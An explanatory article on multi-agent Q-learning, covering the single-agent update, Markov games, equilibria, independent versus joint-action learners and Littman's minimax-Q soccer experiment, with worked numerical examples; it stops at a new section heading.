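# Information requirements of multi-agent Q-learning: why value updates need other agents' actions, and how this limits scaling

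## Q-learning for one agent, and games with several

Q-learning is a method for learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Christopher Watkins devised Q-learning in the late 1980s for a single agent. Multi-agent Q-learning applies it to environments that several learning agents share, such as robots in one warehouse or traders in one market. The reward an agent receives for an action then depends on what the others do at the same moment, so the direct extension of Q-learning stores a value for every combination of all the agents' actions. This requires each agent to see what all the others did, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. Since 1993,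 researchers have studied how much of this information an agent can do without.

### The update for one agent

The single agent acts in a Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r, and the environment moves to a next state s'. The average reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a, not on what happened earlier. The agent tries to maximise its total discounted reward, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1.

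The agent keeps a table with one number for each state and action. This number, the Q-value Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. After each step the agent changes a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_a' Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

The target, r + γ max_a' Q(s', a'), is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current table. The bracketed expression is the gap between the target and the old estimate. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap the agent closes.

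Suppose Q(s, left) is 4. The agent goes left, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a state whose two actions have values of 10 and 6. The target uses only the larger value, so with γ = 0.9 it is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With α = 0.5 the update closes half the gap between 4 and 10, and Q(s, left) becomes 7. If the same transition repeats, the entry rises to 8.5, then 9.25, and so on towards 10.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, divide each round of learning into five steps: the agent observes the state, performs an action, observes the next state, receives the payoff and adjusts its table. The adjustment uses four pieces of data from the round, the state, action, payoff and next state (s, a, r, s'). The agent does not need a model of the environment or a formula for the rewards. In a memoir, *Turing Award 2025*, Watkins recalls finding the theory of Markov decision processes in a 1962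 textbook by Bellman and Dreyfus, whose algorithms computed the best course of action from a complete description of the process. He asked instead what a small animal could learn if it lived inside such a process, met one state at a time and did not know the process's structure.

### Why the values converge

The first proof had a hole in it. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, his doctoral thesis, sketched an argument that the table converges to the correct values. Peter Dayan, then a graduate student at Edinburgh, pointed out that the sketch did not establish convergence with probability 1, and their joint paper of 1992 repaired it. Their theorem covers a finite process with bounded rewards and a table that holds a separate entry for each state and action. It sets two further conditions:

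- The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each state and action, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

The agent has to keep trying every action in every state because an entry it stops updating keeps whatever error it has. Learning rates that add up to infinity let the agent move away from any starting estimate, however wrong, and a finite sum of squared rates makes the random noise in single rewards and transitions die out. A rate of 1/k at the k-th update meets both conditions and makes the entry the average of all the targets so far. A constant rate fails the second condition, but practitioners still use constant rates because, as Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) explain in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the theoretically sound schedules can make learning slow.

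The targets themselves contain estimates, so averaging alone would not remove the error, but the discount factor shrinks it. With a discount factor of 0.9, if no entry in the table is off by more than 10, a target averaged over the possible next states is off by at most 9. A table built from such targets gives new targets that are off by at most 8.1, and repeating this drives the error to zero.

A third condition, implicit in the definition of the process, is that the environment must be stationary, meaning that its response to an action does not change over time. Watkins and Dayan's proof treats each step of experience as a card in an ordered stack and uses the stack to define an artificial decision process. To take action a in state s, one searches down from the top for a card with that state and action and accepts it with probability equal to its learning rate; otherwise the search continues.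 The accepted card gives the reward and next state, and the process continues with the cards beneath it. The Q-values after n steps are exactly the optimal values of this artificial process. As the stack grows, the artificial process approaches the real one, so its optimal values approach the real optimal values. This argument assumes that every card records the same real process. If the environment contains other agents that are also learning, early and late cards record different processes, so the artificial process has no single real process to approach.

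Watkins and Dayan describe the maximum in the rule as "the best the agent thinks it can do" from the next state. The agent need not take that action next. It may explore at random, and the theorem still holds as long as it keeps trying every action in every state, which is why the literature calls Q-learning an off-policy method. The rule does assume that the agent alone chooses the action at the next state, so that it could obtain the best value in its own row. With a second decision-maker in the environment, the agent can choose its own action but not the pair of actions.

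### Games with several agents

The standard model for several decision-makers is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley defined in 1953, before Q-learning existed. Machine learning researchers mostly call it a Markov game. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call it the first general dynamic model of a game. It consists of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a reward function for each agent, and probabilities for the next state. At every step, all agents see the state and choose their actions at the same time. Together, these actions form the joint action (a_1, ..., a_n). The next state and each agent's reward depend on the current state and the whole joint action. With one agent, the model is a Markov decision process. Rewards may be identical for all agents, may sum to zero so that one agent's gain is another's loss, or may follow neither pattern.

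According to *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games*, Shapley assumed that play ends with probability 1. Discounting has a similar effect, since 1 − γ can be interpreted as the probability that the game stops at each step.

A small Markov game will serve as an example. Two agents each choose A or B in state X. If they match, each receives 10; if they differ, each receives 0. The joint action (B, B) leads to a second state, Y, where each agent collects a final 5 whatever it does. Every other joint action ends the game at once. The rewards in X make A and B look equally good, but they leave out the future. With γ = 0.9, the joint action (B, B) is worth 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 14.5 to each agent. These are joint-action values, Q-values stored for a state and a joint action and written Q_i(s, a_1, ..., a_n) for agent i. Set out as the payoffs of a one-shot game, they form the stage game of state X:

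| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10 each | 0 each |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0 each | 14.5 each |

During learning the agents have only estimates of these numbers, so the stage game shifts as the estimates do.

### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected payoff when the other agents' strategies are fixed. In the stage game above, the best response to A is A and the best response to B is B. If agent 2 plays A with probability 0.7, agent 1 expects 7 from A and 4.35 from B, so A is best. At probability 0.5, it expects 5 from A and 7.25 from B, so B is best. The best response changes at a probability of about 0.59. Even if agent 1 knows every payoff exactly, it also needs to know how agent 2 plays to choose its best response.

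A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one for each agent, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Both playing A is a Nash equilibrium of the stage game, since an agent that switches by itself falls from 10 to 0. Both playing B is another, and is better for everybody. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is bad for both agents. Two agents who cooperate lose 1 each, and two who defect lose 3 each. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the cooperator loses 5. Each agent does better by defecting whatever the other does, so at the equilibrium both defect and lose 3.

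In a Markov game, a strategy assigns probabilities to the agent's actions in every state, and the equilibrium condition applies to long-run value from every state. Shapley proved that two-player games with opposed rewards have an equilibrium in which strategies depend only on the current state. Fink extended this to any number of players and any rewards, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*. A game may have several such equilibria, and these results don't determine which one a group of learners will reach.

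Nash equilibrium requires the agents to randomise separately. A coarse correlated equilibrium drops that requirement. It is a probability distribution over joint actions, which a shared random signal might produce, such that no agent gains by refusing in advance to take part and playing a fixed strategy of its own instead. The game of Chicken, which Albrecht and colleagues use as their example of the stricter notion of correlated equilibrium, illustrates this one too. Two drivers head for each other, and each can stay on course or leave:

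| | Agent 2 stays | Agent 2 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 stays** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Agent 1 leaves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Suppose a signal picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3, and tells each driver only its own part. Each driver then expects (7 + 2 + 6)/3 = 5. A driver that ignores the signal faces an opponent that leaves two times in three, and expects about 4.67 whether it always stays or always leaves, so neither gains by opting out. The Nash equilibrium in which each driver independently stays with probability 1/3 also yields about 4.67, so coordination raises the expected payoff here. The stricter correlated equilibrium also requires that neither driver can gain by disobeying after hearing its advice. The two notions coincide when each player has two actions but can differ when players have three or more.

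### What an agent might know

Suppose that agents 1 and 2 play Chicken with those independent probabilities, and that in one round agent 1 stays and agent 2 leaves. Five kinds of information could reach agent 1:

| Kind of information | What agent 1 would learn |
|---|---|
| The state | The two cars are on a collision course |
| Its own reward | 7 |
| The other's action | Agent 2 left |
| The other's reward | 2 |
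| The other's strategy | Agent 2 leaves with probability 2/3 |

Single-agent Q-learning uses the state, the agent's own reward and its own action, which it always knows. An agent that knew the payoff table could infer from its reward of 7 that the other driver left, but a learner starts without the table. Game theorists usually assume that every player knows the whole game, including everyone's rewards. In multi-agent learning, as Albrecht and colleagues describe it, an agent typically does not know even its own reward function and learns it one sample at a time.

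Seeing the other agent's actions gives much less information than knowing its strategy. One departure gives agent 1 little information about the probability of 2/3. A hundred rounds would usually be enough to estimate that probability to within about five percentage points, but only if agent 2 played the same way throughout. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019), a survey of the theory, notes that self-interested agents can rarely see each other's strategies or rewards, and get at most samples of each other's actions. In the extreme case, an agent is an independent learner, which sees only its own action and reward. An agent may also see only part of the state.

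An agent can need different information while learning than while acting. In a Markov game the current state is enough for acting, because an equilibrium strategy can be a rule that maps the state to probabilities over the agent's own actions. A driver that has settled on staying with probability 1/3 needs no more information about its opponent, agent 2. Finding that probability is harder because it depends on agent 2's payoffs, being the value at which agent 2 does equally well by staying and by leaving. In correlated play the state may not be enough for acting, because agents may also need a shared signal when they choose.

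When engineers train agents in a simulator, a central controller can collect every agent's actions, rewards and observations. After training, each agent acts on its own observations. Zhang and colleagues point out that many applications have no such controller. In those applications, agents may share information with their neighbours over a communication network, or they may exchange nothing at all.

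In a Markov game, an agent's Q-learning update depends on the other agents' behaviour in two ways. First, agent i must know the joint action just played to identify which entry Q_i(s, a_1, ..., a_n) to change. Second, its target requires a value for the next state, which depends on actions nobody has taken yet, so observing the last step perfectly is not enough. Does an update therefore require the others' actions, as well as their rewards or strategies, or can an agent learn good play from the state and its own reward?

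## 1993–1998: ignoring the other agents or recording their actions

The simplest way to use Q-learning in a game with several agents is to leave its update rule unchanged. Each independent learner i applies Watkins's rule to a table of its own actions only, Q_i(s, a_i). The target needs a state value V_i(s'), the long-run reward the agent expects from s' onwards, and the learner uses its largest entry for s'. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: a critical survey*, found two faults in the rule. Q_i(s, a_i) leaves out the other agents' actions, although the reward and the next state depend on them. The maximum entry is also no longer a sensible value for the next state, because the agent chooses only its own action there.

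They correct the first fault by storing joint-action values instead, but the second fault remains. In Chicken, the largest entry in either driver's table is 7, for staying on course while the other driver leaves. If both drivers used 7 as the value of the state, each would be counting on the other to leave, and no outcome pays 7 to both.

### What an independent learner's values measure

Suppose the other agents play fixed strategies. Write a_-i for the list of all their actions and P(a_-i | s) for the probability of that list in state s. Whenever agent i takes a_i in s, the others' actions are a fresh draw from this distribution, so the independent learner's targets average out to

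Q_i(s, a_i) = Σ_a_-i P(a_-i | s) Q_i(s, a_i, a_-i)

provided both sides use the same value for the next state. An independent learner's entry is therefore the joint-action value averaged over whatever the others happen to be doing.

In a simple coordination game, two agents each choose a first or a second action, and both receive 10 if they match and 0 if they do not. The four joint-action values are 10, 0, 0 and 10. An independent learner has only two values, and they depend on its partner:

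| Partner chooses the first action | Value of the first action | Value of the second action |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |

When the partner shifts from 80% to 20%, the two values swap and the learner's best action changes, but the four joint-action values stay the same.

The learner adjusts slowly to the shift. Suppose it has tried each action 100 times against the first kind of partner, averaging its rewards with the learning rate 1/k. After the shift, the entry for the first action falls from 8 and the entry for the second rises from 2, and they meet at 5 only after another 100 trials of each. A constant learning rate of 0.1 shortens this to about seven trials of each action, but the entries then keep fluctuating by about 0.9 around the correct values, because each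 new reward is either 10 or 0.

When the partner is also learning, it changes in response to the first agent, which then changes in response to the partner. This is the moving-target problem. The chance of reaching s' after a_i also depends on how often the other agents take each of their actions, so it drifts as they learn. Watkins and Dayan's convergence theorem therefore does not apply, though the agents can still converge if every agent's strategy eventually settles.

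An independent learner also cannot tell why its rewards vary. Albrecht's lecture slides *Multi-Agent Learning II* give the example of Rock-Paper-Scissors, where an agent that plays Rock receives +1 against Scissors and −1 against Paper but records only its own action and the reward. *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, a 2012 survey by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, lists three possible causes when the result of an action changes: a team-mate has changed its strategy, a team-mate is exploring, or the game itself is random. Exploration becomes a bigger problem as the number of agents grows. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, the chance that at least one is exploring is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1, that is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

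### Hunters that share what they see

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning: Independent vs. Cooperative Agents* (Tan, 1993) was an early test of how much agents gain from each other's information. It simulated hunters chasing randomly moving prey on a grid, and compared hunters that learned alone with hunters that shared information in different ways. Each hunter could move in four directions and saw only part of the grid around it. Its state was the relative position of the nearest prey in view. It learned by ordinary Q-learning, with a reward for a capture and a small penalty for every move without one.

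In the first experiment, a scout that could not catch prey reported its moves and sightings to a hunter. The hunter then needed fewer steps per capture, and the gain grew with the scout's range of vision. When two hunters scouted for each other, the benefit also depended on range, and at the shortest range sharing made training worse because a hunter could not keep a prey in view long enough for its partner to learn to catch up.

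Tan's second experiment let hunters share what they had learned. Some pairs used a single table, some averaged their tables at intervals, and some passed on the full sequence of steps that led to a capture, which the partner then replayed as its own experience. All three methods sped up learning, but the hunters ended up performing no better than independent ones. Each hunter could catch a prey alone in this task, so its partner's experience only gave it more data about a problem it could have solved by itself.

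In the third experiment, two hunters had to be next to the same prey, or on top of it, to capture it. With two prey on the grid, independent hunters learned to run straight at the nearest one. They succeeded when they happened to pick the same prey and were penalized when they did not, and their performance kept fluctuating. Tan's explanation was that they "ignore each other". A hunter's table had one entry for a given prey position, whether its partner was close by or far away. When Tan added the partner's relative position to the state, the hunters learned more slowly at first, then overtook the independent ones. Hunters that also shared their sightings started even more slowly but finished better. The ordering was the same with a single prey.

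Tan's cooperating hunters knew more about the state, but each still learned values only for its own four moves, not for joint actions. The experiment therefore shows that hiding part of the state from an agent can hurt its performance, but it does not test the effect of hiding the other agents' simultaneous choices. Tan also noted that the number of states a hunter must learn about can grow exponentially with the number of agents it keeps track of.

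### Two kinds of learner

Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier (1998) isolated the effect of seeing other agents' actions by removing the state. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, they studied agents that repeatedly play the same one-shot game and all receive the same reward. With no next state, the update needs no discounting or maximum and reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [ r − Q(a) ]. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, two terms that are still used. Joint-action learners record every agent's actions and learn a value for each joint action.

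In the coordination game, the independent learner keeps two values and the joint-action learner keeps four. Claus and Boutilier consider the independent method appropriate for an agent that does not know others exist, cannot identify their actions, or has no reason to think they act strategically. An agent that can see the others' actions may also choose to ignore them.

To find a best response, the joint-action learner also has to predict what its partner will do. For this Claus and Boutilier borrowed a method from game theory called fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Each agent counts how often every other agent j has taken each action and uses the relative frequency P_j(a_j) as its belief about j's strategy. It then computes an expected value for each of its own actions:

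EV(a_i) = Σ_a_-i Q_i(a_i, a_-i) × Π_j≠i P_j(a_j)

If the partner in the coordination game has chosen the first action in 7 rounds out of 10, the expected values are 0.7 × 10 = 7 and 0.3 × 10 = 3.

The product in the formula assumes that the other agents choose independently, but Claus and Boutilier concede that learning can correlate their choices. Suppose two partners always choose the same action, and each of the two actions comes up half the time. An agent that keeps a separate count for each partner will estimate a 50% chance that they choose differently, even though it has observed every round and they never have.

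Both kinds of learner chose their actions by Boltzmann exploration, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(value/T) and the temperature T falls over time. If two actions have values of 8 and 2, an agent picks the better one 65% of the time at T = 10 and 99.8% of the time at T = 1. The agent therefore explores widely at first and later settles on the action that looks best.

### Why seeing the actions helped so little

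If both agents in the coordination game always choose at random, an independent learner's values for the two actions both go to 5, so it learns no preference between them. With Boltzmann exploration, a few chance matches on one action make it look slightly better to both agents, so they choose it more often and match more often. Claus and Boutilier ran 100 trials of 50 interactions with each kind of learner. The independent learners coordinated quickly, ending on the first action in about half the trials and on the second in the rest. The joint-action learners were slightly more likely to have coordinated after a given number of interactions.

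This is because a joint-action learner, even with perfect knowledge of all four payoffs, reduces them to two expected values before it acts by averaging over its partner's past behaviour. An independent learner facing the same partner receives rewards that average about 7 for the first action and about 3 for the second, the same values the joint-action learner computed above. Both learners then use these values in the same exploration rule. Claus and Boutilier attribute joint-action learners' small remaining advantage to larger differences between their values, which push Boltzmann exploration a little harder towards the better action.

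A joint-action learner that counts its partner's actions from the first round adapts no faster than an independent learner when its partner's behavior changes. In the earlier example, the partner had chosen the first action in 80% of 200 rounds. After the switch to 20%, the observed frequency of that action takes another 200 rounds to fall to one half, exactly as long as the independent learner took to equalize its two averages. Claus and Boutilier regard this as the main drawback of joint-action learners, since beliefs based on long experience take a lot of contrary experience to change.

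Only an agent that sees its partner's actions can discard outdated beliefs about the partner while keeping what it has learned about the payoffs. Claus and Boutilier mention early experiments, not reported in detail, in which agents based their beliefs on a limited window of recent rounds, and they found this to be of considerable practical value. With a window of 20 rounds, the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner plays the new action would pass one half about 10 rounds after the partner switched. Its four joint-action values would stay the same, because the payoffs did not change. An independent learner can also give more weight to recent rewards, but its values combine the payoffs with the partner's behaviour, so discarding old information about the partner also discards information about the payoffs.

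An agent that sees its partner's actions also learns more from each round. An independent learner that tried the second action twice in ten rounds and failed to match its partner both times gives that action a value of 0. A joint-action learner can use all ten rounds, including the eight in which it played the first action, to estimate how often its partner would have matched the second, and it values the action at 3. This advantage is significant in a short run but shrinks as the independent learner collects more trials.

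### When the average hides the best joint action

Coordination is easy when the only mistake is to miss a match. Claus and Boutilier also tested two games in which mistakes are expensive, and here both kinds of learner can settle on the wrong outcome. In the penalty game, k is zero or negative:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 10 | 0 | k |
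| **Agent 1 plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | k | 0 | 10 |

Both agents receive the amount in the cell. The best outcomes are for both to play a or both to play c. Early in learning, however, each agent chooses more or less at random. Against a random partner, a and c are each worth (10 + k)/3 on average and b is worth 2/3, so b looks best whenever k is below −8. With k = −100, a and c are each worth −30, and both agents come to prefer b. Each then sees the other playing b, to which b is the best response, so they keep playing it and receive 2 instead of 10. In Claus and Boutilier's simulations of joint-action learners, the chance of reaching one of the best outcomes depended on the size of the penalty k, and they report the same pattern for independent learners.

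The climbing game is harder:

| | Agent 2 plays a | Agent 2 plays b | Agent 2 plays c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Matignon and colleagues calculate that, against a random partner, a is worth −6.33 to agent 1, b is worth −5.67 and c is worth 1.67. Agent 2 also finds c best, so the pair starts at (c, c) for a reward of 5. This is not an equilibrium, because agent 1 can get 6 by switching to b, and agent 2 can then get 7 by following. Claus and Boutilier's learners took this path and stopped at (b, b). Neither agent can gain by moving from there alone, and the 11 at (a, a) stays out of reach because the first agent to switch to a gets −30.

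The agents cannot reach even the payoff of 7 until they explore less. Suppose agent 2 plays c most of the time and tries a and b with probability x each. For agent 1, b is then worth 6 − 35x and c is worth 5 − 10x, so agent 1 will not switch to b until x falls below 0.04, which means agent 2 explores in less than 8% of rounds. But the less the agents explore, the more slowly they gather evidence for switching. Claus and Boutilier warn that these delays could make convergence impractical in complicated games.

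They nevertheless state a theorem that both kinds of learner reach an equilibrium with probability approaching 1. It requires the usual conditions on learning rates, endless exploration of every action, and an exploration probability that falls to zero. The paper argues informally that a group at an equilibrium leaves it only through a run of simultaneous exploratory moves, which becomes ever less likely, while a group not at an equilibrium eventually finds an improving move. Shoham and colleagues treat the result as a conjecture. Later proofs for independent learners cover modified forms of the rule. Even if the theorem holds, it guarantees only that the learners reach some equilibrium, which could be (b, b) in the climbing game.

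Matignon and colleagues later measured how often independent Q-learners reach the best joint action, tuning the exploration schedule for each game. Over 500 trials, the learners succeeded 97% of the time in the penalty game with k = −100 and 16% in the climbing game. Success in the penalty game depended heavily on the tuning, ranging from 0% to 96.6% when they varied only how quickly the temperature fell.

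This kind of failure can occur without large penalties. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) describes a game with no negative payoffs. The agents earn 10 if both play *a* and 0 if only one does. Any combination of the other two actions earns between 5 and 7. With a partner that acts at random, *a* averages 3.33 and the other actions average 3.67 and 4.33, so learners that compare average payoffs move away from the best joint action. Wei and Luke call this relative overgeneralization, a term they take from research on evolutionary algorithms.

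### Using the joint values without averaging them

Joint-action learners stuck at (b, b) in the penalty game have all the information they need to do better. Their tables contain a value of 10 for both (a, a) and (c, c), so they have learned that (b, b) is a poor outcome, but their rule for choosing actions doesn't use those values directly. Claus and Boutilier tried three rules that do. Each starts from MaxQ(a_i), the joint-action value of a_i when the other agents choose the best match for it.

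The first rule, Optimistic Boltzmann, explores using only MaxQ. In the penalty game with k = −10, a and c both have a MaxQ of 10 and b has 2, so the agents concentrate on a and c, but nothing helps them choose the same one. If each picks a or c at random, they get 10 half the time and −10 the other half. Their average is 0, less than the 2 they would get from (b, b). The rule did badly in Claus and Boutilier's test.

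Weighted Optimistic Boltzmann multiplies MaxQ by the agent's estimate of the probability that its partner will play the matching action. Against a partner that plays each action a third of the time, a and c score 3.33 and b scores 0.67, whereas plain expected value gives 0 for a and c and 0.67 for b. When the partner starts to favour a, the score of a rises and that of c falls, so the agents can agree. This rule reached one of the best outcomes every time. A third rule, which scores each action by the average of MaxQ and the ordinary expected value, did too, and it earned more reward while learning. These were small tests on one game, and Claus and Boutilier call them preliminary.

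For games without randomness, they were too pessimistic in thinking that little could be done for independent learners, which have no joint values to consult. In a method that Lauer and Riedmiller published in 2000, an independent learner raises the value of an action when a new target exceeds the old estimate and ignores lower targets. In the climbing game, its entry for a rises to 11, for b to 7 and for c to 6 or 5, depending on the agent. These are the MaxQ values, and the learner finds them without seeing its partner's actions. Each agent also keeps its current choice until it finds a better one, which stops two agents from switching back and forth between equally good outcomes. The method found the best joint action in all 500 of Matignon and colleagues' climbing trials.

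The optimistic learner loses this advantage when rewards are random. In one version of the climbing game, (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7. The optimistic learner uses 14 as its estimate for b and prefers b to a, and its success rate drops to 7%. An agent that sees the joint action can average the rewards for (b, b) separately and get 7, so it can tell whether a low reward came from chance or from its partner's mistake. Some independent learners can also handle random rewards to a degree. One that weights its optimistic estimate by how often the best reward recurs found the best joint action in every trial of this version, but in only 58% of trials when every joint action gave one of two rewards at random.

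### Games with more than one state

Claus and Boutilier left games with several states for later work, and pointed out why they would be difficult: the value of reaching a state can hinge on whether the agents coordinate once they get there. Shoham and colleagues write out the natural extension of their method, which replaces the maximum with the best expected value under the agent's beliefs:

V_i(s) ← max_a_i Σ_a_-i P_i(s, a_-i) Q_i(s, a_i, a_-i)

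Here P_i(s, a_-i) is agent i's estimate of how likely the others are to play a_-i in state s. Albrecht uses the same quantity for choosing actions and for the target. An agent that does not observe the others cannot use this rule, because the estimate comes from their recorded actions.

Such a target can undervalue the state X described earlier, where both agents playing A is worth 10 to each and both playing B is worth 14.5. If agent 1 has seen agent 2 play A on 70% of past visits, its best response is A and the rule gives X a value of 7. If the two agents later settle on B, the value of X is 14.5. With γ = 0.9, a joint action that pays nothing and leads to X is worth 6.3 by the first estimate and 13.05 by the second.

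So the joint-action values, which stayed fixed in the one-state games, also change once the game has several states. Agent 1 saw every action agent 2 took, but the entry was still wrong by more than half because it partly depended on a forecast of how the two would play in X. That forecast can be based on how often each action was played in the past. From 1994 onwards, other researchers tried to compute it from the payoffs of the stage game.

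## 1994–2003: replacing the maximum with a prediction of the others' play

Whatever an agent believes about the others, it can update its joint-action values by a rule of the same form:

Q_i(s, a_1, ..., a_n) ← (1 − α) Q_i(s, a_1, ..., a_n) + α [ r_i + γ V_i(s') ]

This is Watkins's rule rearranged, with agent i's own reward r_i and a state value V_i(s') in place of the maximum. To compute V_i(s'), the agent has to predict how all agents will play in the next state. Between 1994 and 2002, researchers proposed five ways of making this prediction, two of which require the agent to observe the other agents' rewards as well as their actions.

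Suppose the game has just moved to a state in which agent 1 picks a row and agent 2 picks a column. Each cell gives the joint-action value for agent 1, then for agent 2:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 4 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 3 | 5, 2 |

Agent 2 does better in the left column whichever row agent 1 picks. The value of this state to agent 1 depends on the method:

| Method | What agent 1 expects agent 2 to do | What agent 1 must see besides the state and its own reward | Value to agent 1 |
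|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, Foe-Q | Whatever is worst for agent 1 | Agent 2's actions | 5/3 |
| Belief-based learning | What it did on past visits (here, each column half the time) | Agent 2's actions | 3 |
| Nash-Q | Its part of a Nash equilibrium | Agent 2's actions and rewards | 2 |
| Friend-Q | Whatever is best for agent 1 | Agent 2's actions | 5 |
| Correlated-Q | Its part of a correlated equilibrium | Agent 2's actions and rewards | 2 |

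With γ = 0.9, the next state adds between 1.5 and 4.5 to the target. Two agents with the same experience and the same tables could therefore compute targets for the same entry that differ by as much as 3.

### Assuming the worst

Michael Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, restricted the problem to two players with exactly opposed interests. One player's gain is then the other's loss, so a single table describes both. His algorithm, minimax-Q, values a state by the most the agent can guarantee itself there:

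V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π is a probability distribution over the agent's own actions a, and o is the opponent's action. In the example, if agent 1 plays the top row with probability p, its expected value is 1 + p against the left column and 5 − 5p against the right. The worst case is best when the two are equal, at p = 2/3, where both are 5/3. Always playing the top row would guarantee only 0, and always playing the bottom row only 1.

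With more actions, the agent solves a linear program to find the largest v such that some mixture of its actions earns at least v on average against every action of the opponent. For Rock-Paper-Scissors the answer is v = 0, with each action played a third of the time. The agent has to randomise because it cannot see the opponent's current move. In games with alternating turns, such as checkers or backgammon, it can see the position after the opponent's last move, so a plain maximum and minimum over the table are enough.

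Minimax-Q uses the same data as single-agent Q-learning, plus the opponent's action. It does not need the opponent's strategy, because it takes the minimum over all the opponent's possible actions. In principle, the agent could train against any opponent and learn the same values, provided the opponent keeps trying all of its own actions, which the agent cannot ensure through its own exploration.

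Like the maximum it replaces, the minimax value does not amplify errors in the table. If no entry is off by more than 10, the amount the agent can guarantee itself is also off by at most 10, and discounting then shrinks the error, as it does for one agent. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári published a proof of convergence in 1996. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls learning only later that the corresponding exact calculation, for a game whose rules are known, dated from 1953. He had thought Markov decision processes were the older idea, but they came four years later.

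### The soccer experiment

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple soccer game. Two players share a 4-by-5 grid, and one of them has the ball. At each step, each player chooses to move one square north, south, east or west, or to stand still, and the moves happen in random order. A player that tries to enter the other's square stays where it is, and the other player gets the ball. Carrying the ball into the right goal scores a point and resets the board. A defender can therefore block an attacker by standing where the attacker wants to go. If the attacker always does the same thing in a given position, a clever defender can block it forever.

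Littman compared minimax-Q with ordinary Q-learning, which kept no record of the opponent's action. With each method he trained one policy against an opponent that moved at random and another against a second learner of the same kind. Training lasted one million steps, and the learners picked a random action a fifth of the time. He then measured the four policies against three kinds of opponent. The first moved at random, and the second followed simple rules that he had written by hand. For the third, he froze each policy and used ordinary Q-learning to train a challenger specifically to beat it. The table gives the percentage of completed games that each policy won:

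| Opponent | Minimax-Q, trained against random play | Minimax-Q, trained against minimax-Q | Q-learning, trained against random play | Q-learning, trained against Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-written player | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Trained challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The four policies did equally well against the random player. Against the hand-written player, ordinary Q-learning produced both the best and the worst results. Littman examined these two policies and found that one had happened to learn a perfect defence against this particular opponent, and that a slightly different opponent would have reversed the result. Neither Q-learning policy scored a goal against the challengers.

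In a fair game, the correct minimax policy should break even against any opponent, so win rates of 35.0% and 37.5% are lower than the theory predicts. Littman concluded that a million steps against a random player were too few for convergence. Minimax-Q also took longer to beat a weak opponent. After both learners had trained against a random player, the Q-learner completed 11,300 games in 100,000 steps against that player, and minimax-Q completed 6,500.

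The experiment changed two things at once, because the minimax-Q players recorded the opponent's actions and also chose their own at random. Littman attributed the Q-learners' collapse largely to their deterministic play, but the two features are hard to separate. In the example, Agent 1 needed all four of its joint-action values to work out that it should play the top row two times in three. A learner with one number per row could choose at random, but it could not calculate the safe probabilities.

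### Predicting from past play

Belief-based joint-action learners, which extend Claus and Boutilier's method to several states, predict the other agents' play in each state from how often those agents have chosen each action there. A learner then values the state by its best response to that prediction. If agent 2 has played each column half the time, the top row is worth 1 to agent 1 and the bottom row 3, so the state is worth 3.

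Suppose agent 2 settles on the left column, which it prefers. As the recorded frequency of left rises, the bottom row loses value, and the state's value falls from 3 to 5/3 when the frequency reaches 5/6. Agent 1 then switches to the top row, and the state's value climbs to 2 as the frequency approaches 1. It never goes below the minimax value of 5/3, because the expected payoff of a best response to any prediction is at least what the agent could guarantee with no prediction. If the prediction is wrong, however, the agent may earn less than this. While it still expects left only half the time, agent 1 plays the bottom row and receives 1 each time agent 2 plays left.

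### Predicting from everyone's rewards

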